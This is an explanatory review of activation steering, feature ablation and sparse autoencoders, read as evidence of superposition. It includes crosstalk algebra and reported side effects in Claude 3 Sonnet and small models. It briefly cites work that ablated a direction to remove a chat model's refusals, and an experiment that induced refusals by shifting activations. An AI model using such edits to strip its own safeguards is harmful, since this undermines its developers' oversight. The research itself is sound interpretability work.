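# Side effects of activation steering and feature ablation as evidence of superposition

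## Steering, ablation and features that share dimensions

Activation steering and feature ablation change a neural network's behaviour by editing its internal state while it runs, without retraining it. Steering adds a direction to the network's internal vectors, and ablation removes one. Researchers apply both to large language models, sometimes to control behaviour (to make a model more concise, for example) and sometimes to test whether a direction they have found does what they think it does. Both kinds of edit also tend to change things the researchers did not target. One proposed explanation for these side effects is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions for those features must then overlap, so an edit along one of them will disturb others.

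### Activations and feature directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers share one running vector per token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything earlier layers have added. An edit made at one layer therefore stays in the sum for all later layers to read, unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

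A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: that the text is in French, say, or that it mentions a dog. Steering rests on the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The activation h is then approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present. A later layer can detect a feature by projecting the activation onto a readout direction, which may or may not be the same as the direction that wrote the feature in. The best-known support for this picture comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite that result and add a reason to expect such a format,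 which is that a network built mostly from linear operations can pick out a direction in a single step. The picture does not fit everything. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle that takes up two dimensions, and Barez and colleagues treat the one-direction-per-feature assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings.

### Five directions in a plane

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they are perpendicular, 1 when they are identical and −1 when they are opposite. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so if five features share it, some of their directions must overlap. The most even arrangement points them at the corners of a regular pentagon. Each direction then has an overlap of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and about −0.81 with the other two. If only one feature is present, at strength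 1, a reading along a neighbour's direction is still about 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent, a false reading called crosstalk.

Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in small networks. They trained a model to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them, varying how often each feature was absent. When all five were usually present, the model represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions because two of them seldom appear together, and a threshold on the readout can remove much of the faint crosstalk that one feature produces alone. Spaces with more dimensions can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions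 can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines a set of features as being in superposition if every feature overlaps at least one other and a single decoder can recover the value of each to within a stated error. The second condition is needed because a network gains nothing from features it can no longer distinguish. Small trained networks meet both conditions, but superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress.

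People often infer superposition from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. This inference is weak because neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't interfere with each other. If the directions of two features lie along the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, no information is lost, and steering along one does not change the reading of the other. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that the definition of superposition has to concern the angles between features, which a rotation preserves, rather than the responses of neurons, which it changes. Polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks with enough neurons to represent every feature separately, when random initial weights happen to assign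 several features to one neuron. In the residual stream, the individual axes have no special role, so features can lie in any direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody hands the researcher a list of a trained model's features. The usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. It has two steps:

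z = σ(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

The first step turns the activation h into a long list of coefficients z, where σ is a function that sets most of them to zero. The second step adds up the corresponding directions to give ĥ, an approximation of h. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises using many coefficients at once.

Each coefficient belongs to one latent. The column of D for latent k is its decoder direction dₖ, which the latent adds to the activation when it is active. The rows of U detect when each latent should be active. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the decoder directions as better estimates of features than the rows of U, reasoning that a good detector also has to compensate for whatever else is in the signal.

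Anthropic trained such dictionaries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent that is active on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and on mentions of it in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. "Latent" is a more cautious term than "feature" because a dictionary entry is only an estimate of a feature, and learned dictionaries make several known kinds of error. A dictionary's size is also weak evidence of superposition. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were ever active, but the researcher sets the number of latents in advance, and Barez and colleagues point out that the method can return interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

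### Three interventions

The simplest edit adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αd

Here α sets the strength. The direction d may be the decoder direction of one latent. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added such a direction at the last token of each text, with α fixed at 1. The direction may also be a steering vector for a whole behaviour, usually the mean activation over prompts that express the behaviour minus the mean over prompts that suppress it. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) added such vectors at every token of the prompt and the answer, with a scaling factor to keep strengths comparable between layers.

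Clamping fixes a latent at a chosen value. In the procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen follow, the researcher runs the autoencoder, sets aside the error e = h − ĥ, replaces the coefficient zₖ with the chosen value a, decodes, and adds the error back. Everything except latent k cancels, which leaves

h′ = h + (a − zₖ)dₖ

Clamping thus also adds a multiple of the decoder direction, but the amount varies by token. It is large where the latent was inactive and zero where its activation was already a. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, found that clamping steered worse on average than adding a fixed amount, though clamping worked markedly better on the larger of the two models than on the smaller. Clamping at a = 0 switches the latent off.

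Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

After ablation, a readout along v returns exactly zero. Replacing v with −v gives the same result. Researchers usually apply the formula at every layer and token because later layers could otherwise write the component back, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains. A permanent version makes the same subtraction in the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses this version to erase knowledge of a concept, following earlier work that removed a chat model's tendency to refuse requests.

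Switching off a latent can have quite different effects from ablating its direction v. Switching it off subtracts only the amount that the autoencoder attributes to that latent, which is zero at tokens where the latent is inactive. Ablating the direction subtracts the entire component along v at every token, regardless of its source.

### Off-target effects and how to measure them

An off-target effect is any change in features or behaviour other than the one the intervention was meant to produce. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) used the term and reported that turning up a latent for awareness of gender bias raised the model's score on a test of gender bias and, unexpectedly, its score for age bias. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* focuses instead on specificity, meaning that an intervention alters only the intended property. It distinguishes preserving fluency and unrelated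 abilities from preserving closely related behaviours, and also tests whether the related behaviours are preserved on unfamiliar inputs.

Side effects can be measured at three levels, and the level closest to the intervention is that of the other latents. Duan steers at one layer, runs a second autoencoder at a later one (two layers later in GPT-2 small, four in Llama-3.1-8B), and counts how many latents in a fixed panel of frequently active ones change by more than a small threshold. He then divides the count by the size of the effect on the output, so that a latent doesn't appear free of side effects merely because steering it does very little. This method can detect crosstalk before many layers have acted on it, but it relies on the second autoencoder, a learned dictionary that introduces its own errors.

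Another way to measure side effects is to compare the model's predictions with and without the edit. A language model gives every candidate for the next token a raw score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Comparing the logits requires neither a dictionary nor a judge, but the difference includes both wanted and unwanted changes, because the intended effect also shifts the probabilities. Duan therefore also checks whether the shift is in the same direction in different contexts.

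The side effects that matter most to users are changes in the model's behaviour. Ong and colleagues had a second language model rate every answer for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. They generated four samples at each of five steering strengths, and measured the effect of one behaviour's vector on another behaviour as the slope of the second behaviour's score against steering strength. *AxBench* uses a coarser scheme. It scores answers 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the target concept, then combines the scores so that a very low score on any of them greatly lowers the overall score. This captures general damage but doesn't test whether other, unrelated concepts appear.

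Every level needs a baseline, usually a random direction of the same size. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, random directions moved the judged scores by about 0.007 points, far below the smallest effect their design could detect (0.10 to 0.12). *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a direction for positive and negative emotion from three models, which made them worse at classifying sentiment, while removing random directions had no such effect. Researchers can also use this control to avoid reading too much into small changes of wording. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablating a random direction altered 42 of 50 completions in one half of the test and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study remained.

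### What can cause a side effect

Across three models, Ong and colleagues detected side effects in a third to a half of the pairs of behaviours they tested. These side effects are evidence of superposition only if overlap between features caused them. Even overlap would not be enough, because two directions can overlap without any shortage of dimensions, for instance when a network gives related properties similar directions. Shi and colleagues make the general point that a successful intervention can show that a direction has a causal role, but does not by itself show that features outnumber dimensions.

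If overlap causes the side effect, the added direction has a nonzero cosine with another feature's readout direction, and the edit affects that feature as crosstalk. There are three main alternative explanations. The researcher may have steered with the wrong direction, either because the dictionary learned a poor estimate or because, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes, the texts on which a latent is active do not always predict its effect on the output. The steering may have been too strong, which can damage the model's abilities in general, as it did in Anthropic's tests once the steering strength left a moderate range. Or later layers may link two behaviours whose directions are perpendicular at the steered layer, so that a model steered towards short answers also explains less. Several of these causes can act in the same experiment, so researchers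 need to estimate how much of the measured change each one accounts for.

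## How overlap passes an intervention from one feature to another

Simple algebra gives the size and sign of crosstalk from the angles between feature directions. It shows that steering and ablation disturb other features by very different amounts, and it gives predictions that help separate crosstalk from other causes of side effects.

### The reading of a feature before and after an edit

Let rⱼ be the readout direction of feature j, so that the feature's reading is the projection rⱼ·h. Shi and colleagues write the activation as a sum of feature directions plus a remainder ξ that the features do not account for, and the reading then splits into three parts:

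rⱼ·h = (rⱼ·wⱼ)fⱼ + Σ (rⱼ·wᵢ)fᵢ + rⱼ·ξ

The term containing fⱼ is the signal. The sum over every other feature i is the crosstalk. Each of these features that is present adds its strength times its overlap with j's readout. The last term is what the readout picks up from the remainder.

Steering replaces h with h + αd. Everything without an α in it cancels when the old reading is subtracted from the new one, which leaves the crosstalk equation:

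change in the reading of j = α(rⱼ·d)

If both directions have length 1, rⱼ·d is their overlap. The change is proportional to α and does not depend on the text or on whether feature j is present. Clamping latent k at a value a follows the same equation, with a − zₖ in place of α.

Ablating a direction d of length 1 subtracts (h·d)d, so it changes the reading of j by −(h·d)(rⱼ·d). This does depend on the text, through h·d. The simplest case has unit directions, readouts that match the directions that write the features, and only two features present: j and the one that d represents. Write c for the overlap between the two. Then h·d = f_d + c fⱼ, and

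change in the reading of j = −f_d c − fⱼ c²

If the ablated feature is absent, f_d is zero and only the squared term remains, so ablation changes j's reading in proportion to the square of the overlap. Steering changes it in proportion to the overlap itself. With an overlap of 0.1, ablating an absent feature lowers j's reading by 1% of its value, while adding one unit of the same feature changes it by 0.1.

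The term −f_d c is closer to a repair than to damage, though it is of the same order as the side effect of steering. Before the ablation, j's reading was fⱼ + c f_d, which included crosstalk from the feature being removed. Ablation changes the reading to fⱼ(1 − c²), which is usually nearer to j's true value. A comparison with the unedited model will still show a side effect, and later layers that trained with this crosstalk may behave differently without it. Switching off a latent that matches the feature exactly subtracts only f_d d and leaves the reading at fⱼ.

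Real text contains many features at once. Each additional feature i contributes −fᵢ c cᵢ, where cᵢ is its overlap with d. Each contribution is small because it includes the product of two overlaps, but many of them can add up.

### Three directions in a plane

Shi and colleagues consider three unit directions in a plane at 120° to one another, so every pair has an overlap of −1/2. Suppose only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, and each readout matches its feature's direction. The table gives the three readings before and after an edit to feature 1.

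| | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Add one unit of feature 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Ablate direction 1 | 0 | 3/4 | −3/4 |

Without an edit, a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes the two negative readings. It therefore recovers all three features exactly from two dimensions, provided that only one is present at a time.

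Adding one unit of feature 1 lowers the reading of feature 2 to 1/2, as the crosstalk equation predicts, when the intended readings for the three features were 1, 1 and 0. Feature 1 also reaches only 1/2, because feature 2 was already lowering its reading. Getting feature 1 to read 1 takes one and a half units, which cuts feature 2 to 1/4, and adding two units cuts feature 2 to 0. Subtracting two units of feature 1 raises the reading of feature 3 to 1/2, although nothing in the input corresponds to feature 3.

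Ablating direction 1 has a smaller effect. Feature 1 is absent, so the term in f_d vanishes, and feature 2 loses only (1/2)² = 1/4 of its strength.

In the same case, if features 2 and 3 are both present at strength 1, adding one unit of feature 1 cancels the activation to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish three equally strong features from an empty input here, since both give the same activation.

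### Sixteen thousand directions in a residual stream

Overlaps of one half are far larger than those typical of a language model. A more realistic example has 16,384 directions, a common dictionary size, in 2,304 dimensions, about the width of a small model's residual stream. Geometry sets a minimum for the total overlap among these directions.

The overlaps between n unit directions in m dimensions form an n × n table. Each direction has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal sums to n, which is also the sum of the table's eigenvalues. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squares of the entries sum to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, and that total is smallest when m eigenvalues equal n/m each. The squared overlaps in the table therefore sum to at least n²/m, an average of at least n/m per direction.

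For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, n/m is about 7.1. Each direction's overlap with itself accounts for 1 of this. The other 6.1 is spread over the 16,383 other directions, so the average squared overlap is about 0.00037 per pair, which corresponds to a typical overlap of about 0.02.

Adding one unit of a feature thus changes another feature's reading by about 0.02. The squares of these changes sum to 6.1, compared with 1 for the intended change. By that measure, most of the effect is off-target, made up of changes to thousands of other features that are each too small to notice. Ablating an absent feature removes only about 0.0004 of any other feature's strength, before counting the cross terms.

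These figures assume directions spread as evenly as possible. Random directions do nearly as well. Their squared overlaps average 1/m, so each direction's squared overlaps with the others total 7.1 instead of 6.1. Arranging the directions carefully can lower the average only slightly, but it can have a much larger effect on which pairs of features have the large overlaps.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy networks on features that occurred with unequal frequency. The features the networks represented strongly, which were mostly the common ones, had mean squared overlaps close to the theoretical minimum, while weakly represented features had larger overlaps. If language models do the same, steering should disturb rare features more than common ones. Liu and colleagues also measured overlaps in the output layers of four families of open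 language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. This supports the order of magnitude, but output-layer directions represent tokens, and random directions would show the same trend.

Overlap also depends on which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on pairs of features that always occurred together. The networks gave the two features in a pair perpendicular directions when there was room, placed them side by side when there was less, and merged them into one direction when there was less still. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. In a larger network, where two groups of ten features shared ten dimensions, directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap was between features from different groups. If language models follow this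 pattern, steering a feature for computer code should affect other code features less than it affects features for unrelated topics, such as recipes. An evaluation on code would miss those effects on unrelated features.

### Thresholds hide small crosstalk

A network in superposition has to work despite crosstalk even without steering. Suppose 50 features are present at strength 1 and their overlaps with another feature are about 0.02, with random signs. Their combined crosstalk on that feature's reading is typically about 0.02 × √50, or 0.14. Steering a feature with the same overlap adds only 0.02 per unit, so on these assumptions the push has to reach about seven times a feature's normal strength before its crosstalk matches what ordinary text produces.

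A ReLU with a negative bias, −θ, can serve as the threshold that removes much of this noise. It turns a reading x into x − θ if x is above θ, and into zero otherwise. Elhage and colleagues found slight negative biases in their toy networks, which also rescaled their weights to make up for the lost signal. According to Shi and colleagues, a more negative bias removes more crosstalk but also shrinks the real features more.

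The threshold protects only absent features. If feature j is absent, positive crosstalk has no effect until it exceeds θ, and negative crosstalk has no effect at all. If feature j is present and its reading is already above the threshold, any change in the reading also changes the output. The few features that are active in the test text can therefore show crosstalk at strengths where the thousands of inactive ones show none.

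Thresholds also change how side effects depend on the strength of the push. For example, with 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a threshold of 0.1, and no other noise, a push of one unit lifts practically no absent feature over the threshold, because that would take an overlap above 0.1, nearly five times the typical value. A push of two units requires an overlap above 0.05, which about 130 features have, and a push of five units requires only 0.02, which about 2,800 have. Each reading still changes in exact proportion to α, but the number of features that visibly change rises from almost none to about a sixth of the total.

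Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe another way for crosstalk to get past the threshold. A negative bias blocks crosstalk only while the total stays within bounds, and slightly activating many overlapping features, each with the right sign, can make the total arbitrarily large. This matters for steering vectors made from differences between means, which may contain components of many features. The components' contributions to a given readout can cancel, or they can add up to far more than the overlap between a single pair of directions would suggest.

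Language models dampen small changes to their activations. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how far the activations near the output moved. Small rotations had little effect, but the response grew beyond a certain angle. The theory of computation in superposition predicts that a network must suppress interference while preserving real features. It should therefore respond more readily to a change along one feature than to an equally large change along a mixture of features.

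Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by fitting an exponent p to the response. A value of 2 allows at most as many specially sensitive directions as there are dimensions, and a value above 2 removes that limit. Across six models, p was about 2.3 for directions representing concepts such as gender and wealth, smaller but still above 2 for decoder directions from one autoencoder, and about 2 for random directions. The difference is consistent but modest. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 5% further than either direction alone before the response rises sharply.

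In the same experiments, a push in a random direction changed activations near the output less than a push of equal size along a concept direction. Using random directions as a baseline may therefore understate the general disturbance that a push along a real feature causes, regardless of the feature's meaning.

Something other than overlap-specific thresholds could also explain this robustness. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found that activations from natural text lie in separate regions, towards which later layers pull nearby activations. Artificial activations gradually behaved more like natural ones as they passed through more layers. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers occupied two such regions, and moving the activation into the refusal region at a single token was enough to make the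 model refuse a harmless request. On this account, a strong push carries the whole activation over a boundary, and many readings change together whether or not their readouts overlap with d. Both this account and thresholds on individual features predict a sudden rise in side effects at high strength.

### Why the cosine between decoder directions can mislead

The crosstalk equation contains the overlap between the added direction and a readout. Researchers who study autoencoders usually have the cosine between two decoder directions instead. Decoder directions estimate how features are written, so the two quantities agree only if every feature's write and read directions match.

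Steering along feature 1 changes the reading of feature 2 only if feature 2's readout has a component along feature 1's write direction. The cosine between the two write directions doesn't determine this, as an example with two features in a plane shows. Suppose the write directions are 60° apart, an overlap of 1/2. If feature 2's readout is perpendicular to feature 1's write direction, steering along feature 1 leaves the reading of feature 2 unchanged. Now suppose the write directions are perpendicular, so their cosine is zero. Steering along feature 1 will still change the reading of feature 2 if feature 2's readout has a component along feature 1's write direction.

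Flexible readouts cannot remove all crosstalk when features outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that when directions are evenly spread and features vary independently and by the same amount, the best linear readout reduces the total squared error by a factor of n/m, which is 7.1 for the sizes above. But this readout is just the matching one scaled down by the same factor, so it shrinks signal and crosstalk equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. A readout can avoid a few particular features, but it then overlaps more with others.

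Readouts can also make crosstalk run mostly one way, which a cosine cannot express because it is the same in both directions. Elhage and colleagues found an example in a small network that computes absolute values, where one neuron receives two features with weights 2 and −1/2 and sends its output on to them with weights 1/2 and 2. When feature 1 is 1, the neuron's value is 2, and it adds the correct 1 to the output for feature 1 but also a spurious 4 to the output for feature 2. When feature 2 is −1, the neuron adds the correct 1 to the output for feature 2 and a spurious 1/4 to the output for feature 1. Another neuron suppresses the large error. Ong and colleagues found highly asymmetric side effects between whole behaviours, which the cosine between two steering vectors could not explain alone.

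Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat the overlap of readouts with write directions as a set of connections between features. If the write directions are the columns of a matrix W and the readouts are the rows of a matrix R, the product RW gives the effective weight from every feature to every other. Some of these weights are useful. For example, a feature for "Golden Gate" might properly raise one for San Francisco. Others exist only because both features have to share the same few dimensions, and Olah and colleagues call these interference weights. They define an interference weight in two ways, either as the difference between the actual weight and the one the network would have with enough dimensions, or as a weight whose removal does not make the network's predictions worse.

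Side effects through interference weights are crosstalk from superposition, while those through useful weights come from something the network has learned and would remain even if the features had more dimensions. Both appear in the crosstalk equation as a nonzero rⱼ·d, so it does not distinguish them. The size of the weights does not separate them either. When Olah and colleagues trained a toy network to represent 128 features in 16 dimensions, with real connections between some of the features, the useful and interference weights covered overlapping ranges. In the same note, which they call very preliminary, they suggest telling the two apart by comparing networks that started from different random weights. In two simpler toy networks compared this way, the useful weights agreed and the interference weights were independent.

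*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) reports an example of interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. On the direct path from input to output, the strongest connection from the token "IN" led to "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text, so the connection could only make predictions worse. It hardly mattered, because other paths outweighed it in any context where "IN" appeared. Its effect on the output was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential connections from "IN".

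More broadly, Turner and colleagues could delete the least influential 70% of the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 0.01 nats. A connection's size was a poor guide to how much it mattered. A large overlap may therefore do no visible harm during steering, but this is not guaranteed, because Turner and colleagues measured influence on ordinary text. Interference does little harm there partly because the features involved rarely appear together, or because other signals from the context strongly counteract the error. Steering can activate a feature in contexts where it would never normally appear, and the signals that usually cancel the interference may be missing there.

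### Networks whose features are known

Researchers can test the crosstalk equation directly in small networks and the final layers of image classifiers, where they can inspect the feature and readout directions. Most of the evidence in these settings comes from adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a network err. An attack shifts the activation, and each reading changes by the projection of that shift onto its readout, as it does under steering.

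Elhage and colleagues connected superposition to adversarial vulnerability in 2022. In a toy network without superposition, the weights from all the inputs to the output for feature 1 are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition they look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where each ε is a small overlap. An attacker can change every other input slightly, with signs that match the εs, so that the errors add up. When they allowed attacks of up to 10% of the average input size, vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension.

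The original experiment varied superposition by making features rarer, which also changed the test data. Gorton and Lewis repeated it with stronger attacks on networks that had 100 features and 20 dimensions. They argue that this confound should, if anything, hide the effect, since rarer features leave fewer ReLUs open to an attack. They also found that training networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. Networks without this training had about twice the average interference.

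One of their results shows that the number of features per dimension is not enough to predict harm. Vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, even though these networks had more features per dimension than dedicated directions would allow. This fits the crosstalk equation, because each direction in these pairs overlaps with only one other, which leaves an attacker few overlaps to combine. Resistance to attack also does not always require less superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training reduced superposition only when the task was demanding relative to the network's capacity, and that the number of features could grow on simple tasks.

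*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test. The researchers trained linear networks to compress an input into a limited number of dimensions, then add up the evidence for each class and name the class with the most. Because the task has an exact rule, they could check that an attack changed the network's answer without changing the right answer. They derived the most efficient attack from the overlaps between class directions and compared it with attacks found by a standard search method that doesn't use this derivation. The cosine similarity between the derived attack and those found by search was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. For random directions it was about zero.

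They then removed the overlap by giving the networks as many dimensions as classes. The networks learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength they tried. When they added classes without adding dimensions, resistance to attack fell steadily. They also forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others, which remained in superposition. Attacks between those other classes did not affect the perpendicular class's inputs. This last experiment is the most informative for steering because it removes only one feature's overlap, and the side effect on that feature disappears even though the rest of the network is still in superposition.

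Stevinson and colleagues also studied image classifiers, where many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the class directions. An attack that turns a truck into a car has to move the final activation roughly along the car direction minus the truck direction. The crosstalk equation predicts the change for every other class, such as horse or ship, from its overlap with that difference. With 10 classes in 2 dimensions, the predicted pattern had a correlation of 0.89 with the pattern of the actual attacks, excluding each attack's source and target classes. With 10 dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. In their example, making a truck look like a car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship".

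Forcing ten classes into two dimensions also cut the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 59%, so the most compressed networks were worse in other ways. Stevinson and colleagues found the same trend in interference with a different architecture that kept its accuracy. They also produced a similar rise in correlation without directly limiting the number of dimensions, by strengthening weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, so that a 384-dimensional classifier used fewer of its dimensions. As the number it effectively used fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

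However, a correlation of 0.34 remained with 100 classes in 100 dimensions. The class directions still overlapped somewhat, although there was room for all of them to be perpendicular. Across the image experiments, related classes such as cat and dog lay closer together. Some crosstalk therefore remains even without a shortage of dimensions.

Two things limit what these results imply about steering. An attacker searches for the perturbation that does the most harm, while a researcher who steers picks a direction for its meaning, so the harm from steering should be closer to the average than to the worst case. Stevinson and colleagues also conclude that superposition is sufficient for this vulnerability but not necessary. Their experiments show that overlap can cause off-target changes in a predictable pattern, but not how much of the change in any particular language model comes from overlap.

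### What crosstalk should look like

The crosstalk equation predicts that, among features present in the text, those whose readouts overlap more with d should change more, and that the sign of the overlap should give the direction of the change. Checking whether the changes correlate with decoder cosines is a weaker test of the same prediction. If they do not correlate, there may be no crosstalk, or the cosines may be poor estimates of the readout overlaps.

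Side effects should also grow with steering strength, α. Near α = 0, the reading of a feature that is present should change linearly with α, and reversing the steering should reverse the change. Absent features should respond only when steering is stronger, and more of them should respond as it strengthens further. The linear prediction is the more useful of the two, because steering too strongly can damage a model suddenly for other reasons. Ablating a direction whose feature is absent should have far less effect than adding a normal amount of that direction.

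Crosstalk should reach features unrelated in meaning to the target. Links that the network learned for a purpose would normally connect related features, so a change in an unrelated feature is better evidence of interference than a change in a related one. Evidence on which features overlap is mixed. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, overlaps fell between features that do not occur together, while in the image classifiers, similar classes had similar directions. Comparing models trained from different random starting points would only partly help distinguish interference from learned links. The interference weights in the simpler toy networks of Olah and colleagues differed between runs, but Stevinson and colleagues found much the same interference pattern in every run of their classifiers and traced it to the structure of the data.

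Finally, removing the overlap should remove the side effect. A researcher who knows the unit readout rⱼ of a feature can protect it by steering with d − (rⱼ·d)rⱼ, which is perpendicular to rⱼ and so leaves the reading of j fixed at the steered layer. If the target's own readout is d, the push on the target is multiplied by 1 − c². The loss is negligible for an overlap of 0.02 and a quarter for the three directions at 120°. The correction cannot protect every feature once the readouts span the whole space, because no direction is perpendicular to all of them, but it is practical for a few. It can also distinguish causes that a correlation cannot. If feature j still changes after the correction, the change must come from an error in the estimate of rⱼ or from some other route in the later layers.

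## Side effects reported when single autoencoder features are steered

Steering one latent at a time is the simplest way to look for crosstalk in a language model, because the researcher knows exactly which direction the edit adds. Since 2024 several teams have done this and found changes well beyond the intended one, in exam scores, political opinions, translations and medical reports. Few of them compared the latent with a random latent or direction, so it is less clear how much these changes depend on the particular latent. All the language models they used date from 2024, and all but Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size is undisclosed, have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Side effects may be stronger or weaker in larger and newer models.

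### From demonstrations to measurements

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. To support their interpretation of a latent, they aimed to show that its concept is present in the text whenever the latent is active, and that changing the latent's value changes the model's behaviour to match. In the best-known example, turning up the Golden Gate Bridge latent made the model talk about the bridge. In a public demo in May 2024, which Louapre (2025) describes in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, the model answered as if it were the bridge or kept bringing it up.

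Anthropic later described these early steering experiments as qualitative. The researchers turned latents up and down to see whether the output changed in intuitive ways. This method cannot show how much else changed. Templeton and colleagues had also picked their main examples for being easy to interpret. The Golden Gate latent still responds weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, so if steering it made the model mention the Eiffel Tower, it would be hard to say whether that was a side effect or part of what the latent represents.

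The follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering*, used test scores instead of impressions. Anthropic steered 29 latents from the largest dictionary, most of them related to social bias or politics. Steering added a constant multiple of the latent's direction throughout the prompt, including the question, at strengths ("steering factors") from −20 to 20. Two tests measured general knowledge, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research). The others measured social bias and opinions on abortion and immigration. The model answered each question only ten times, so the scores fluctuated even near a factor of zero.

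MMLU accuracy was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 latents, which surprised the researchers, and was similar on PubMedQA. When asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unsteered model gave several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With the latent for gender bias awareness at 5, it gave one ending and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, well outside the range, it wrote about men in elementary school teaching instead of the nurse. Because the limit hardly depended on the latent, the damage outside it is weak evidence about what any particular latent affects.

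### Biases a latent was not named for

Within the usable range, steering some latents changed scores that had little to do with their labels. Increasing the steering factor for the gender bias latent from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and, unexpectedly, the age bias score by 13%. Anthropic suggests that the gender bias score rose because answers focused too much on gender and were scored as biased, but it offers no similar explanation for the age bias score.

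The political latents showed a similar pattern. A latent for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a latent for immigrants taking jobs raised that share by only 3.9. A latent for left-wing politics lowered anti-abortion answers by 47 points and anti-immigration answers from 25% to almost none.

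Some broad effects were welcome. Steering latents for neutrality and for presenting multiple perspectives tended to lower bias in all nine of the test's categories, although steering the neutrality latent may have slightly reduced accuracy on the same test. Whether these changes count as off-target depends on what the researcher wanted the steering to do.

Prompts alone can also produce cross-topic effects. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus et al. (2024) gave the unsteered model a position on abortion or immigration and then asked it about the other topic. The model chose 16% of the anti-immigration answers when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51% when told that it generally opposed abortion. This 35-point difference is larger than the effect of the anti-abortion latent. However, a prompt expressing strong support for abortion rights gave 41%,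 so the pattern was not consistent. Still, the model evidently connects the two topics in its ordinary behaviour, so the latent's effect on immigration answers doesn't by itself show that two feature directions overlap.

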